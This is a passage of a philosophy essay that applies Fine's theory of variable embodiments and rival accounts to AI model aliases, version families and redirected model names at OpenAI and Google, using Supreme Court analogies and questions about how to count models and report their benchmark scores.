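| August 6 | Latest model in ChatGPT for Plus and Pro users | GPT-5.6 Sol | s₄ (unnamed) |
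| October 7 | Latest model in ChatGPT for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users | GPT-6 family | s₅ (unnamed) |
| November 24 | Latest model in ChatGPT for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users | GPT-6.2 family | s₆ (unnamed) |

This is a function F from times to models, as Fine's theory requires. F(July 1) is s₃ and F(September 1) is s₄. F has no value for April 1, because chat-latest didn't exist then. OpenAI calls the six models snapshots, but a snapshot in the strict sense has its own public name. These models don't, so they are just checkpoints.

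Other announcements help to identify them. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI Makes GPT-5.5 Instant the Default ChatGPT Model*, the first was GPT-5.5 Instant. The next two were presumably OpenAI's May 28 and June 24 updates to that model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) suggest that s₄ was an updated GPT-5.6 Sol and s₅ was GPT-6 Sol, and s₆ probably belongs to the GPT-6.2 family. But the name "GPT-5.5 Instant" apparently covers three sets of weights, so it doesn't identify which checkpoint answered.

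The table assumes that each entry brought in a new model, but F could also return to an earlier value. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring had detected more flagged content.

### What comes from the current model, and what needs the history

In June 2026 chat-latest had a context window of 128,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *chat-latest*, an earlier version of the alias's page. A token is a word or part of one, and the context window is how much text the model can work with at once. By July the window was 400,000 tokens, and the maximum answer length had risen from 16,384 tokens to 128,000. On Fine's theory these are pro tem properties, so whatever "chat-latest" names had the smaller window in June and the larger one in July because its manifestation at each time did.

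Price is harder to fit into this account. In both months chat-latest cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. A price at a given time doesn't depend on what came before, but it depends on OpenAI's price list as well as on the model. On August 21 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol to $4 and $20 without announcing a new version. A checkpoint by itself therefore has no price to pass on. The manifestation is better understood as the checkpoint *as* OpenAI currently sells it, an object of Fine's a/P kind. The same may be true for the context window, because a company can cap the length of requests without changing the weights. OpenAI's June 24 entry doesn't mention a longer window, so the increase may or may not have come with s₃.

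Other properties depend on chat-latest's history. It had changed twice by July after its launch, and three more times by early December, but none of the six checkpoints has changed. If something has changed five times, it must have lasted from May to December, and a variable embodiment with F as its principle would meet that condition.

On the shorthand reading, the history belongs to the name, and OpenAI moved a label five times without any model changing. That reading is unusually natural here because an alias is a pointer. OpenAI's systems presumably contain an entry that pairs "chat-latest" with a model, and somebody edits it. But that entry has no context window. If a programmer said in July that chat-latest had a 400,000-token window and had already changed twice, then on this reading the first claim would be about a model and the second about a name, much like the earlier sentence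 about Claude's refusal and its years on the market.

### Did the rule change?

In June, chat-latest pointed to the latest *Instant* model in ChatGPT. On August 6, OpenAI dropped the word "Instant" and said that chat-latest pointed to the latest model for Plus and Pro users. The October entry only added users on two more paid plans, Business and Enterprise.

OpenAI gave no reason, but changes to ChatGPT suggest one. GPT-5.5 Instant had gone out to all users, so "the latest Instant model" was clear enough. On August 6, Plus and Pro users got the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for Free and Go users that week, so the rule now had to specify which users' model it meant. The word "Instant" was also ceasing to identify a model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, GPT-6 Sol now runs at every setting from Instant to Extra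 High, so "Instant" describes how long the model thinks.

The August wording changed the rule for which model chat-latest points to. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol to eligible paid plans on July 9, but the changelog has no update to chat-latest until August 6. Under the new rule, chat-latest would have pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol during those four weeks instead of GPT-5.5 Instant.

Whether chat-latest survived the change depends on what a principle is. Baratella distinguishes between a function as a set of pairs and a function as a rule that takes an input and returns a value.

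If principles are sets of pairs, the change of rule is irrelevant. The pairs ⟨July 1, s₃⟩ and ⟨September 1, s₄⟩ belong to one set however OpenAI chose s₄, so one variable embodiment has lasted since May. This makes persistence too easy, because the answer would be the same if OpenAI had chosen s₄ by lottery. Sets of pairs also make the exact dates essential. If OpenAI had delayed the November update by a day, the pairs would have been different, so a different object would have existed, when surely the same chat-latest would just have changed a day later. Fine could make the function depend on possible situations as well as times, but a function that gives the right model in every possible situation is already close to being a rule.

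If the principles behind chat-latest are simply the rules OpenAI published, then changing the rules creates a new object. On that view, a second object took over the name on August 6 and a third in October, even though adding Business and Enterprise in October may not have affected which model OpenAI chose. Few programmers would agree that chat-latest had been three different things since May.

OpenAI's conduct suggests that it follows a more general rule than the ones it has published. On October 26 it began releasing GPT-6.1 Terra to users on all four plans, in Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for longer tasks and for programming. Read literally, the October rule now required chat-latest to switch to Terra, but chat-latest didn't change for another month. Similarly, in July OpenAI had added GPT-5.5 Instant Mini to ChatGPT as a fallback for users who had reached their limits. This was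 literally the latest Instant model, but OpenAI stated that the API was unaffected. The published rules therefore probably summarize a looser practice of giving programmers the main model that people use for ordinary chat in ChatGPT. That practice continued through August 6, and if it is the actual rule, chat-latest has referred to the same role all along.

It is hard to know how general to make the rule, though. The nearest thing chat-latest has to a charter is its page, which provides for new models but not for new ways of choosing them. On Lasagni's account of groups, a change that the charter doesn't address is survivable unless something else that grounds the group rules it out. At the far end is the rule "whatever OpenAI points the name at." It covers every actual change, but it would also cover pointing chat-latest at an image generator. (Google's redirected model names are a better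 test of whether a developer's choice can ever be wrong.)

### One model with two names

The model behind chat-latest has no name of its own besides the alias, but some other OpenAI models do. In August, OpenAI announced a feature for both gpt-image-2 and gpt-image-2-2026-04-21. The second is a snapshot's name, and the first looks like an alias for it. If so, requests to either name go to the same model weights, and testing both at the same moment could not tell them apart.

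The name gpt-image-2 and the dated name might still refer to two objects, because OpenAI could point gpt-image-2 at new weights next year but couldn't do that with the dated name. Philosophers have argued the same way about a statue and its clay. The clay could survive being squashed and the statue couldn't, so by Leibniz's law they are two things, despite being in the same place. The usual reply is that there is one thing under two descriptions, and the apparent difference is an illusion of language. Fine (2003) argues in *The non-identity of a material thing and its matter* that this reply has intolerable consequences for how language works, and that the original argument should stand.

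Aliases allow a different reply. OpenAI describes an alias as pointing to a model, so "gpt-image-2 could have new weights next year" can mean that OpenAI could give the name to another model. On this reading the sentence is true, and only one model has to exist now.

Users of ChatGPT's business version could choose "Latest" or "GPT-5.6 Sol" from a menu, and for a while both choices presumably led to the same model. When GPT-6 arrived, OpenAI moved the people who had chosen "Latest" to GPT-6 and left the others on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two groups had made different requests, because "Latest" meant whichever model was newest at the time.

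Fine's theory implies that the snapshot and the thing the alias names are two objects, even if OpenAI never moves the alias. It may well never move the gpt-image-2 alias, since it released its later image models under new names, GPT-Image-2.5 and GPT-Image-2.6. On the theory, the snapshot is only part of what the alias names. But many philosophers accept that nothing can have just one proper part, because taking a part away should leave something behind. A committee of three still has two members when one is removed, whereas a lineage with one seat seems to contain nothing except its current model.

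Koslicki reports that Fine told her the principle is also a part, and a permanent one, whereas the manifestation is temporary. He also rejects the requirement that something be left over once a part is taken away. For instance, the set whose only member is Socrates is not Socrates, although it has nothing else in it. On this view, chat-latest has a way of getting to s₇, which s₆ lacks.

### Does every function have an object?

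Fine holds that there is a variable embodiment for any "suitable" function from times to things, but Koslicki objects that he never explains what would make a function unsuitable. For example, a function could pick out a car now, divided like a sandwich into a left half, a thin middle slice and a right half, and a bouquet of flowers on another continent a moment later. Nothing in Fine's theory rules out a single object that is first the car and then the bouquet. Fine had criticized an earlier theory of parts for allowing monsters, such as a part of a ham sandwich that itself had Cleopatra as a part, and Koslicki thinks Fine's own theory allows plenty of them.

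Monstrous model lineages are easy to construct. Let H give the model behind chat-latest on even-numbered days and a coffee machine in the lobby of the US Supreme Court on odd-numbered days. The lineage /H/ has a manifestation every day, takes its pro tem properties from that manifestation, and is identical only to itself. It also changes far more often than chat-latest. On July 20, 2026, it had a 400,000-token context window, and on July 21 it made espresso.

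If /H/ exists on the same terms as chat-latest, it means very little that chat-latest meets Fine's conditions. In *A Positionalist Alternative to the Notion of a Variable Embodiment*, a summary of a talk, Friederike Moltmann traces the problem to a lack of structure. A part can usually be replaced because of the structure around it, and a bare function from times to things leaves that structure out.

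Moltmann starts from positionalism, the view that a relation comes with distinct positions in no particular order. Loving, for instance, has a position for the lover and one for the loved. Fine rejected positionalism, but Moltmann thinks newer versions avoid his objections. An object's structure consists of such relations joined together. Each position can be reserved for a particular thing, left open, or partly specified, and the last two kinds allow replacement. Moltmann also finds traces of positions in ordinary words such as "replace" and "instead," since "stead" once meant "place."

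One of Moltmann's examples, the water in a container, has a single position, identified by its relations to the container's parts. For chat-latest, the container would be OpenAI's service, and the position belongs to whatever answers requests sent to that name and also handles ordinary chat in ChatGPT. A language model can do that but a coffee machine can't, so the position rules out /H/. August 6 poses little difficulty, because Moltmann requires only that the structure stay the same or have "relative continuity" over time, and the name, the incoming requests and the link to ChatGPT all continued.

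However, "relative continuity" is about as vague as Ritchie's later criterion. The theory can also admit monsters again if a structure may include any relation. For example, some things meet the strange condition of being chat-latest's model on an even day or the coffee machine on an odd day. Moltmann therefore needs a limit on relations, just as Fine needs one on functions.

Fine's best reply is probably to accept /H/ but deny that it is a problem. He has suggested that principles may be conceptual, and that we needn't treat the objects they generate as part of what ultimately exists. His later "method of postulation" develops this idea. On that view, what there is depends on what we have postulated, and we postulate something by reinterpreting "there is" to cover more, rather than by making a new object. This doesn't satisfy Koslicki, because trees and people would then have the same standing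 as the car that turns into a bouquet. Her objection is serious for a theory of trees, but much less so for chat-latest, which nobody thinks exists independently of what OpenAI and its customers do.

Fine would still have to explain why "chat-latest" refers to the object with F as its principle and not to one of the countless others that share its current model. The obvious answer is convention. Koslicki, in *The Threat of Thinking Things into Existence*, discusses a similar answer from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who held that we can't speak a thing into existence unless our conventions and practices have a place for it. Koslicki replies that we then need to know how practices support some objects and not others. For chat-latest, we can at least describe the practice. Programs send requests to the name, customers pay for the answers, and OpenAI announces each change so that people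 can test their software against it. Nobody does anything like this with /H/. But this reply makes the claim that a lineage exists almost trivial, and evidence is needed instead for the claim that people have a practice that singles it out.

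## Gemini Flash: several versions served at the same time

OpenAI's chat-latest refers to one model at a time. Gemini Flash, Google's line of fast and fairly cheap language models, can refer to several at once, because Google releases new versions often and usually leaves the old ones running. Programmers can keep requesting an old version by name for months.

Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available on May 19, 2026, meaning Google considered it ready for ordinary commercial use. Gemini 3.6 Flash followed on July 21, 3.7 Flash on August 13 and 3.8 Flash on September 2. All four ran side by side until October 8, when Google started sending requests for two of them to newer versions. These dates come from Google's (2026) changelog for programmers.

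Two older versions were also running. Gemini 2.5 Flash still had customers. Google launched Gemini 3 Flash as a preview in December 2025, and the changelog lists neither a general release nor a shutdown for it. In the table, a dot means Google was serving the version at the end of that day.

| Version | May 19 | July 21 | August 13 | September 2 | September 15 | October 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
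| 2.0 Flash | ● | | | | | |
| 2.5 Flash | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 3 Flash Preview | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 3.5 Flash | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| 3.6 Flash | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 3.7 Flash | | | ● | ● | ● | |
| 3.8 Flash | | | | ● | ● | ● |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

On September 15, there were six versions of Gemini Flash, or five without the preview. Google also had three versions of Flash-Lite, a cheaper model for simple work in bulk, and various image and speech models with "Flash" in their names. Google lists Flash-Lite as a separate product, so six seems a better count than nine.

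This is awkward for Fine's theory, because a principle gives one manifestation for each time. If the manifestations of Gemini Flash are single versions, F(September 15) can be 3.5 Flash or 3.8 Flash but not both. Saying that each of the six versions manifested the lineage separately wouldn't help, because a variable embodiment shares the pro tem properties of its manifestation, and the versions had different ones. On September 1, for example, Google gave 3.6 and 3.7 Flash a feature for searching long videos, and its announcement did not include 3.5 Flash. If 3.5 and 3.6 Flash had each manifested the lineage, Gemini Flash would have both had the feature and lacked it.

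### Versions and copies

Google presumably runs many copies of each Flash version, in many data centers, so counting versions is different from counting running copies. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) distinguish several things one might count, including the model, which is defined by its design and weights. A *physical instance* is a particular piece of hardware running the model, and a *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation. Physical and virtual instances don't always match one to one, because machines in New York, Texas and California may handle successive messages in one conversation, while a single processor works on several conversations at once.

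Copies of a model all have the same weights, so they don't give Fine's theory a second manifestation. They can still disagree, as when Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who tell two copies incompatible things about recent events, so that one copy's belief contradicts the other's. But the copies disagree only because they received different information, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash can give systematically different answers to the same input.

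Researchers who test language models usually count versions. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well models operate particle physics software, covered 42 deployments but only 41 model versions, because it tested one version, Llama 3.3 70B, both on a local machine and through an online service. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) drew its models from the catalog of OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. The entries it left out included four aliases of models already on the list and four faster ways of serving such models.

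Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, argue that much of the writing about these models assumes some answer to when two of them are the same but offers no framework for counting them. They propose four levels of analysis, based on an analogy with software and on social epistemology, the study of the social side of knowledge. Beckmann and Butlin report that, on this view, the level at which we should count can vary with context.

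Gemini Flash is a good example of why the level matters, even with a rough list of things to count that is not Jones and colleagues' own:

| Thing counted | Number on September 15 | Who might want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Product lines | 1 | A shopper comparing Flash with its competitors |
| Versions | 6 | A researcher planning a test |
| Names for requesting them | At least 7, with the alias gemini-flash-latest | A programmer |
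| Running copies | Presumably very many | An engineer buying hardware |
| Conversations | Presumably more still | A philosopher who thinks each conversation has its own mind |

For legal liability, *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. In principle, two versions could then count as one agent, or one version as several.

It's easy to confuse a group with its members. In Wilhelm's example, Teri is on a college's hiring committee, which is one of the faculty committees, but Teri is not a faculty committee. Likewise, 3.8 Flash is one of the Flash models and Flash is one of Google's product lines, but 3.8 Flash is not a product line. The puzzle about September 15 is how one line relates to six versions, so counting copies more carefully won't solve it.

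### A score for Gemini Flash

Suppose a tester gave all six versions the same exam on September 15. The invented scores were 40 for 2.5 Flash, 54 for 3 Flash Preview, 62 for 3.5 Flash, 64 for 3.6 Flash, 70 for 3.7 Flash and 76 for 3.8 Flash. A newspaper then reported that "Gemini Flash scored 76."

Most researchers would object that the report leaves out the version. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) includes a reporting checklist that calls for the exact model name, version and date of access, and warns against generic labels like "ChatGPT." These instructions are hard to follow consistently. The checklist's example of a good name ends in a date, but the study's answer lists one of its models only as "gpt-4o."

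Sometimes no exact name is available. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used several models through OpenRouter, including Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenRouter offered no fixed snapshots, so the study identified each model by the name in the request and the date of access. A name and a date are enough to identify the model behind chat-latest if OpenAI didn't change it that day, but "Gemini Flash, September 15" could refer to any of six models.

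This advice covers how to report tests and doesn't settle whether a lineage exists. Anyone who thinks one does still has to say what Gemini Flash was on September 15, and there are at least five possible answers.

### The model behind gemini-flash-latest

Google's alias gemini-flash-latest points to one Flash model at a time. One could say that only this model manifests the lineage and that the older versions are former manifestations, much as a town may have several living ex-mayors but only one mayor.

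According to Google's list of models, a "latest" alias points to the newest release of a particular kind of model, even if it is a preview. Google moves the alias with every new release and gives two weeks' notice by email. On September 15, the newest release was 3.8 Flash, so by this rule Gemini Flash was 3.8 Flash and the newspaper was right.

But September 15 was only thirteen days after the release of 3.8 Flash. If Google sent its notice on release day and waited the full two weeks, the alias still pointed to 3.7 Flash and the right score was 70. The last move listed in Google's changelog is to 3.5 Flash on May 19, and if the alias hadn't moved since, the right score was 62. Google has been slow to move it before, pointing gemini-flash-latest to 3 Flash Preview on January 21, five weeks after launching that model on December 17, 2025.

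This uncertainty doesn't refute the proposal. Google's servers sent requests for gemini-flash-latest to some model on September 15, and under the proposal that would determine what Gemini Flash was, whether or not outsiders could find out.

A more serious objection is that the other versions were still in service. Unlike a former mayor, who can no longer sign anything official, 3.5 Flash was still answering requests from customers who had chosen it. Google recommends that most production software use a specific stable version, so the model behind the alias may not have been the one that mattered most to customers. When Google released 3.8 Flash, it described the model as "our most intelligent Flash model," which implies that there were other Flash models to compare it with.

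If chat-latest names a variable embodiment, gemini-flash-latest presumably does too. But that object may not be Gemini Flash, because the alias might refer only to the newest part of something larger, as "the newest member" refers to only one part of a committee.

### One seat with six occupants

Fine allows a seat to be empty or to hold several occupants. For example, a family's structure may have seats for a father, a mother and a child. A single-parent family can have the same structure with one parent's seat empty, and a family with two fathers can have it with both in the father's seat. By the same reasoning, Gemini Flash could have a single seat that held six models on September 15.

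This gives the principle a single value again. On September 15, Gemini Flash was one whole containing all six models. That whole, F(September 15), is a rigid embodiment of the models, related by Google's offering them together as versions of Flash.

This account explains why hardly anyone would say that Gemini Flash stopped existing, even briefly, when Google shut down 2.0 Flash on June 1. Three other versions were still running. In this respect, a lineage with overlapping versions is more like the Supreme Court than the office of Chief Justice, even if it has only one seat.

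The idea of an empty seat is less useful for Gemini Flash than for a family. When a father leaves a family, the mother and child remain and are still related to each other. If Google withdrew every Flash model for a week, no models would be left to make up a manifestation, so on Fine's theory Gemini Flash would stop existing for that week, just as the Chief Justice did between Rehnquist and Roberts.

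The exam score is also a problem. Fine holds that how a whole gets its features depends on what kind of thing it is. For example, a grapefruit has the color of its flesh, and a ballpoint pen has the color of its ink. Gemini Flash would therefore need a rule for turning six scores into one.

If Gemini Flash's exam score is the average of its models' scores, which seems the fairest rule, it can rise without any model improving or a new one being added. The six scores average 61, which none of the models got. If Google then shut down 2.5 Flash, the average would rise to about 65.

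Another rule is to use the best version's score, which would make the newspaper right. But people also say that Gemini Flash is cheap or fast, and the version that scores best on an exam may be neither the cheapest nor the fastest. Google promoted 3.6 Flash partly as costing less than 3.5 Flash. If the rule picks the best version for each property separately, Gemini Flash might be described as having one version's score and another's price, which no customer could buy together.

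All six models occupy one seat and so have the same position, which means their position can't justify using the newest, 3.8 Flash, for everything. Fine, by contrast, can appeal to position when a chief financial officer acts for a company. To favor 3.8 Flash, we would have to add relations among the occupants, such as one version being newer than another. The lineage would then have more structure than a single seat, though that may be the right way to describe it.

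Perhaps there is no such rule, and Gemini Flash as a family had no score on September 15, although each of its versions did.

### Six models together

On Fine's account, the six models make up a seventh thing, but Uzquiano's theory of plural embodiment doesn't require one. His example is a queue, which seems to be nothing over and above some people in a certain spatial arrangement. Similarly, Gemini Flash on September 15 could be just the six models meeting some condition, such as being offered by Google under that name.

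On this view, the principle picks out several things at once, just as the question "Who was on the committee in 2022?" has a single answer that names three people, "Dev, Ben and Chloe." Wilhelm calls groups of this kind "variably plural embodiments" because different models can meet the condition at different times.

A statement about several things can be true of each of them or only of all of them together. "The students wore hats" means that each student wore one, but "the students surrounded a building" is true only of the group. "Gemini Flash scored 76" is false on both readings, because five of the six versions scored less and the six didn't take the exam as a team. "Gemini Flash scored at least 40" is true because each version did, and "Gemini Flash answered a million questions today" could be true of the six together even if no single version answered that many.

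This seems about right to me as a standard for careful speech, but ordinary speakers are often less careful. A reporter who writes "Gemini Flash scored 76" probably means 3.8 Flash. A defender of the plural view can say that the reporter used a general name for one of the things it covers, as someone might say "the Joneses phoned" when only one of them did.

The plural view still has to explain why these six models belong together. On Wilhelm's theory, any things that exist at the same time make up a group, even a trout and a turkey. So there is a group of six Flash models, but there is also a group of just 2.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Ritchie wants a theory of social groups to include only those that common sense recognizes and that help explain things. The six would probably pass her test if models could be members of social groups, since they share a name and customers choose among them. On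 Uzquiano's view, the condition determines which models belong, so it has to specify what makes a model a Flash model.

### A seat for each version number

A structuralist could give each version number its own seat. Gemini Flash would then have had six seats on September 15, each with one occupant, and the seats could have relations such as "is the successor of." This would give the lineage some of the internal structure it lacks when it has only one seat.

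Giving each version its own seat also makes sense of the exam results. The model in the 3.5 seat scored 62 and the model in the 3.8 seat scored 76, so Gemini Flash as a whole has no single score. The newspaper should have said which seat it meant.

The idea of a single seat fits Gemini Flash poorly because one model rarely replaces another in the same seat. According to Google, a stable name points to a specific model and stable models "usually don't change," so the 3.5 seat would normally have the same occupant for as long as it existed. The lineage resembles a club that creates a post for each new member and abolishes it when that member leaves. The club may well persist, but not because different people fill the same posts over time.

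Each release would also have changed the structure of Gemini Flash, so on Ritchie's strict 2013 account one lineage would have ended on July 21, another on August 13 and another on September 2. Her later account and Fine's theory both allow such changes, but then something other than its seats has to make it the same lineage. The obvious candidates are its name and Google's continuing control of it.

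Defining a seat by version number doesn't guarantee that it has only one occupant at a time. Google offered a September 2025 preview of 2.5 Flash alongside the stable 2.5 Flash until it shut the preview down in February 2026. The preview and stable releases of 3.1 Flash-Lite also overlapped for a little over two weeks in May 2026. If each release was a different checkpoint, these seats had two occupants at once. Giving every checkpoint its own seat would avoid this, but then "seat" would just be another word for "checkpoint."

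### A family without a lineage

Finally, one could deny that there is any lasting thing called Gemini Flash. On this view, there are only particular models, and "Gemini Flash" is a convenient label for some of them. The label applied to six models on September 15, and there is no further question about which was *the* Gemini Flash.

Researchers often use "family" in roughly the sense defined by *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), as a collection of models from one provider that typically share features but differ in key respects, such as size. The paper tested 41 models from five families, whose names, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, include a version number. Google similarly puts 2.5 Flash in "the 2.5 family" with 2.5 Pro, a larger model, and lists 3.5 Flash under Gemini 3. Grouped this way, 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash belong to different families, and "Gemini Flash" includes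 models from both.

A family of this sort has no exam score of its own, and there is little reason to expect its members to score alike. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, notes that researchers lack good principles for deciding which findings about one model will hold for another, or even which class of models it should represent. A shared brand name is a poor substitute for such principles. "Gemini Flash scored 76" should therefore be read as a claim about one model, and readers need to know which version was tested.

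Calling models a "family" doesn't by itself rule out a lineage, though. Human families can outlast their members, and a nuclear family is one of Fine's examples of a variable embodiment, because it stays the same family when a child is born. Someone who denies that there is a lineage has to use "family" as a biologist does, for a class of similar or related things. The cat family, for example, includes saber-toothed cats and tigers, but it isn't a single animal that changed from one into the other.

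*The Pando Problem*, an essay about what counts as an individual AI, suggests that it may be natural to treat a model family as one individual if it is continually updated but keeps a fairly consistent character, name and deployment. That description fits a product like ChatGPT better than Gemini Flash, whose older versions kept working after newer ones arrived. Still, the six Flash models on September 15 were more than a class of similar things, because Google had released them in order and told 2.0 Flash customers which newer models to use when it shut that version down.

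On any one day, it makes little difference whether we call the six models a mere family or follow Uzquiano and say that Gemini Flash is the six together. The two views differ in how they describe change over time. If Gemini Flash is a lineage, it lost 2.0 Flash and gained 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between May and September, whereas if it is only a family, Google stopped selling one model and started selling three others. The changelog is compatible with both, but people who plan around "the next Flash" treat the releases as belonging to one continuing product. That makes the plural view more attractive than picking a single version, as long as its defenders accept that Gemini Flash often has no score of its own.

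## Google's redirected model names: what a developer's designation settles

On March 9, 2026, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed its name, gemini-3-pro-preview, at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so programs that requested the older model got answers from the newer one. On October 8, Google redirected two of the Flash versions that had been running side by side, sending requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash and requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

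More recent redirects cross from one product line to another. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Google's notices, since December 1 Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash and requests for 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash-Lite. On December 15, Google will start sending requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which it released in October as its most capable model, to Gemini 4 Carbon.

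After a redirect, one could say either that the old model has a new manifestation, as the office of Chief Justice did when Roberts succeeded Rehnquist, or that the old model is gone and its name now points to a different one.

### Forwarded mail

The checkpoint previously served as gemini-3-pro-preview can't have a new manifestation, because its weights never change. If anything does have a new manifestation, it is a longer-lasting object that the name refers to, and its manifestation at any time is whichever model handles requests sent to that name. On this view, 2.5 Pro still exists and became a Flash model on December 1.

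Redirecting requests from one model's name to another model doesn't seem to make them the same model. When Justice O'Connor retired in 2006, a clerk might have passed a letter addressed to her about a pending case to Samuel Alito, who took her seat, but nobody would have concluded that O'Connor was now Alito. A letter to "the Chief Justice" is different because it is addressed to whoever holds the office. The alias gemini-flash-latest works like that title, but gemini-3.5-flash seems more like O'Connor's name.

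In its records, Google mostly treats redirects as forwarding. It lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview as "Shut down", although the name still works. Customers who request 2.5 Pro now pay the price of 3.8 Flash, and Google has told them to change the name in their code. Google's usage logs also record the specific model, according to a reply in *Inconsistent Model Name*, a thread on Google's developer forum where Ravi_Sharma87 asked why requests to gemini-flash-latest appeared on the dashboard as gemini-2.5-flash.

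The other view, that a model lasts as long as requests to its name get answers, also makes a model's survival depend on where customers buy it. Google sells many of the same models to businesses through a separate service, Vertex AI, where a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*. On this view, the same model could outlive its retirement on one Google service but not on the other.

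Some redirects do look like continuity, though. On November 6 Google redirected requests for gemini-embedding-2-preview to gemini-embedding-2. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so software can compare texts by meaning. Lists from different models usually can't be compared, so a new model can force customers to process all their documents again. Google said customers wouldn't have to do so this time, because the two models' numbers were compatible. Customers of 2.5 Pro, by contrast, had to handle changes to how programs make requests. Google redirected the old name in both cases, so a redirect alone is poor evidence that anything has persisted.

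### Four powers

Designation involves at least four powers. One company holds all of them over Gemini, whereas the United States divides the equivalents among several bodies.

| Power | Example from Google | Nearest equivalent at the Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an occupant | Switching gemini-pro-latest to Gemini 3 Pro Preview in January 2026 | The president nominates a justice and the Senate confirms the choice |
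| Opening or closing a seat | Giving 3.6 Flash a name of its own in July; shutting down 2.0 Flash in June | Congress sets the number of justices by law |
| Redirecting a name | Sending requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash in October | A clerk forwards a former justice's mail |
| Rewriting the rule of succession | Editing the page that explains when "latest" names move | Congress and the states amend the Constitution |

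OpenAI used the last of these powers in August, when it changed which ChatGPT model chat-latest follows.

At Google, redirecting a model name can also choose the seat's next occupant, whereas forwarding Justice O'Connor's mail could not have made anyone a justice. In January, Google pointed gemini-pro-latest at gemini-3-pro-preview, and on March 9 it pointed gemini-3-pro-preview at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Unless Google had already moved gemini-pro-latest without listing the change, programs that used it also switched models on March 9, even though the alias still pointed to the same name.

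Human institutions sometimes use one power to serve the purpose of another as well. In 1866 Congress voted to shrink the Supreme Court as seats became vacant, which kept President Andrew Johnson from filling them.

### Who is bound, who can object and who accepts

A model lineage can be real even though a developer decides which checkpoint fills the seat. John Roberts is Chief Justice only because a president and a majority of senators chose him. The two cases differ in the rules that govern the decision.

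Bush could choose Roberts but couldn't seat him without the Senate, and no later president can dismiss him over a ruling. Even small organizations bind themselves this way. The main example in *Organisations and Variable Embodiments* (Ferrario, Masolo and Porello, 2018) is a scholarly society, the International Association for Ontology and its Applications. Its executive council must approve new members. Amending its statute requires a meeting of at least three quarters of the members and the agreement of a majority of those present.

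Google has published rules too, but they constrain it less. In its list of models, Google promises at least two weeks' notice before it deprecates a preview model. On February 26, it announced in its changelog that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in eleven days. If the promise already applied and customers hadn't heard earlier some other way, Google broke it, and the redirect still took effect. In September, Google said that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and that it would serve them "until further notice," which it gave on November 2.

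Customers can object, as many did in May 2025 when Google began sending requests for the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro (name ending in 03-25) to a new preview (name ending in 05-06). On the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a post in *Discussion of gemini-2.5-pro-05-06* relayed an announcement that the new model was the "direct successor / replacement" of the old one and that users needn't change anything.

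Developers disagreed in a thread on Google's forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. One said the new model was failing many of their company's internal tests. Another praised the March model as the first to keep its position in an argument and turn out to be right. The developers mainly complained that they had taken the date in the name as a promise that the model would stay the same. Techzine, a trade news site, reported one developer's view that existing prompts and evaluations were no longer reliable because they were actually running on a different model.

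Google replied formally after eight days, according to the thread's later title. Google (2026) recorded that it redirected both the March and May names to the stable version of 2.5 Pro on June 26.

The developers had no vote comparable to the Senate's, but neither do most people affected by a judge's appointment. A customer who wrote in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* was losing an older Flash-Lite preview, the only model that had done one task reliably. A lawyer who had liked arguing before O'Connor was in much the same position when she left the Court. But unlike a president appointing a judge, Google doesn't need a second body's agreement.

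Unlike a judge, a checkpoint also can't accept or refuse its post. Roscoe Conkling turned down a seat on the Supreme Court in 1882 after the Senate had confirmed him. But a checkpoint can still fill a seat, because many human seats don't require acceptance. The heir to the British throne becomes monarch as soon as the previous one dies, before agreeing to anything. The weakness of the rules is a more serious problem, because without rules it is hard to see how a designation could ever go wrong.

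### When the announcement, the rule and the servers disagree

When people disagree about which step completes an appointment to office, a court can decide. In 1801 President John Adams signed a commission making William Marbury a justice of the peace, and the secretary of state sealed it, but nobody delivered it before Adams left office, and the new administration refused to deliver it. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the Supreme Court ruled that the signature and seal had completed the appointment, but that the Court had no power to order the delivery.

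Google also designates a model in several steps, usually an announcement, a published rule, and a server setting, and these can pick out different models. Under Google's rule, a "latest" name moves with every new release, after two weeks' notice. Google released Gemini 3 Pro Preview on November 18, 2025, but didn't move gemini-pro-latest to it until January 21, nine weeks later. If the rule was the same then, the name should have pointed to the new model for most of that time, but the servers hadn't switched. A programmer trying to explain a program's odd behavior would have needed to know the server setting, while a complaint that the alias was out of date would have relied on the rule.

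Outsiders can't always find out which model the servers are running. In *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a developer was happy with the model behind that alias but couldn't find a way to identify it.

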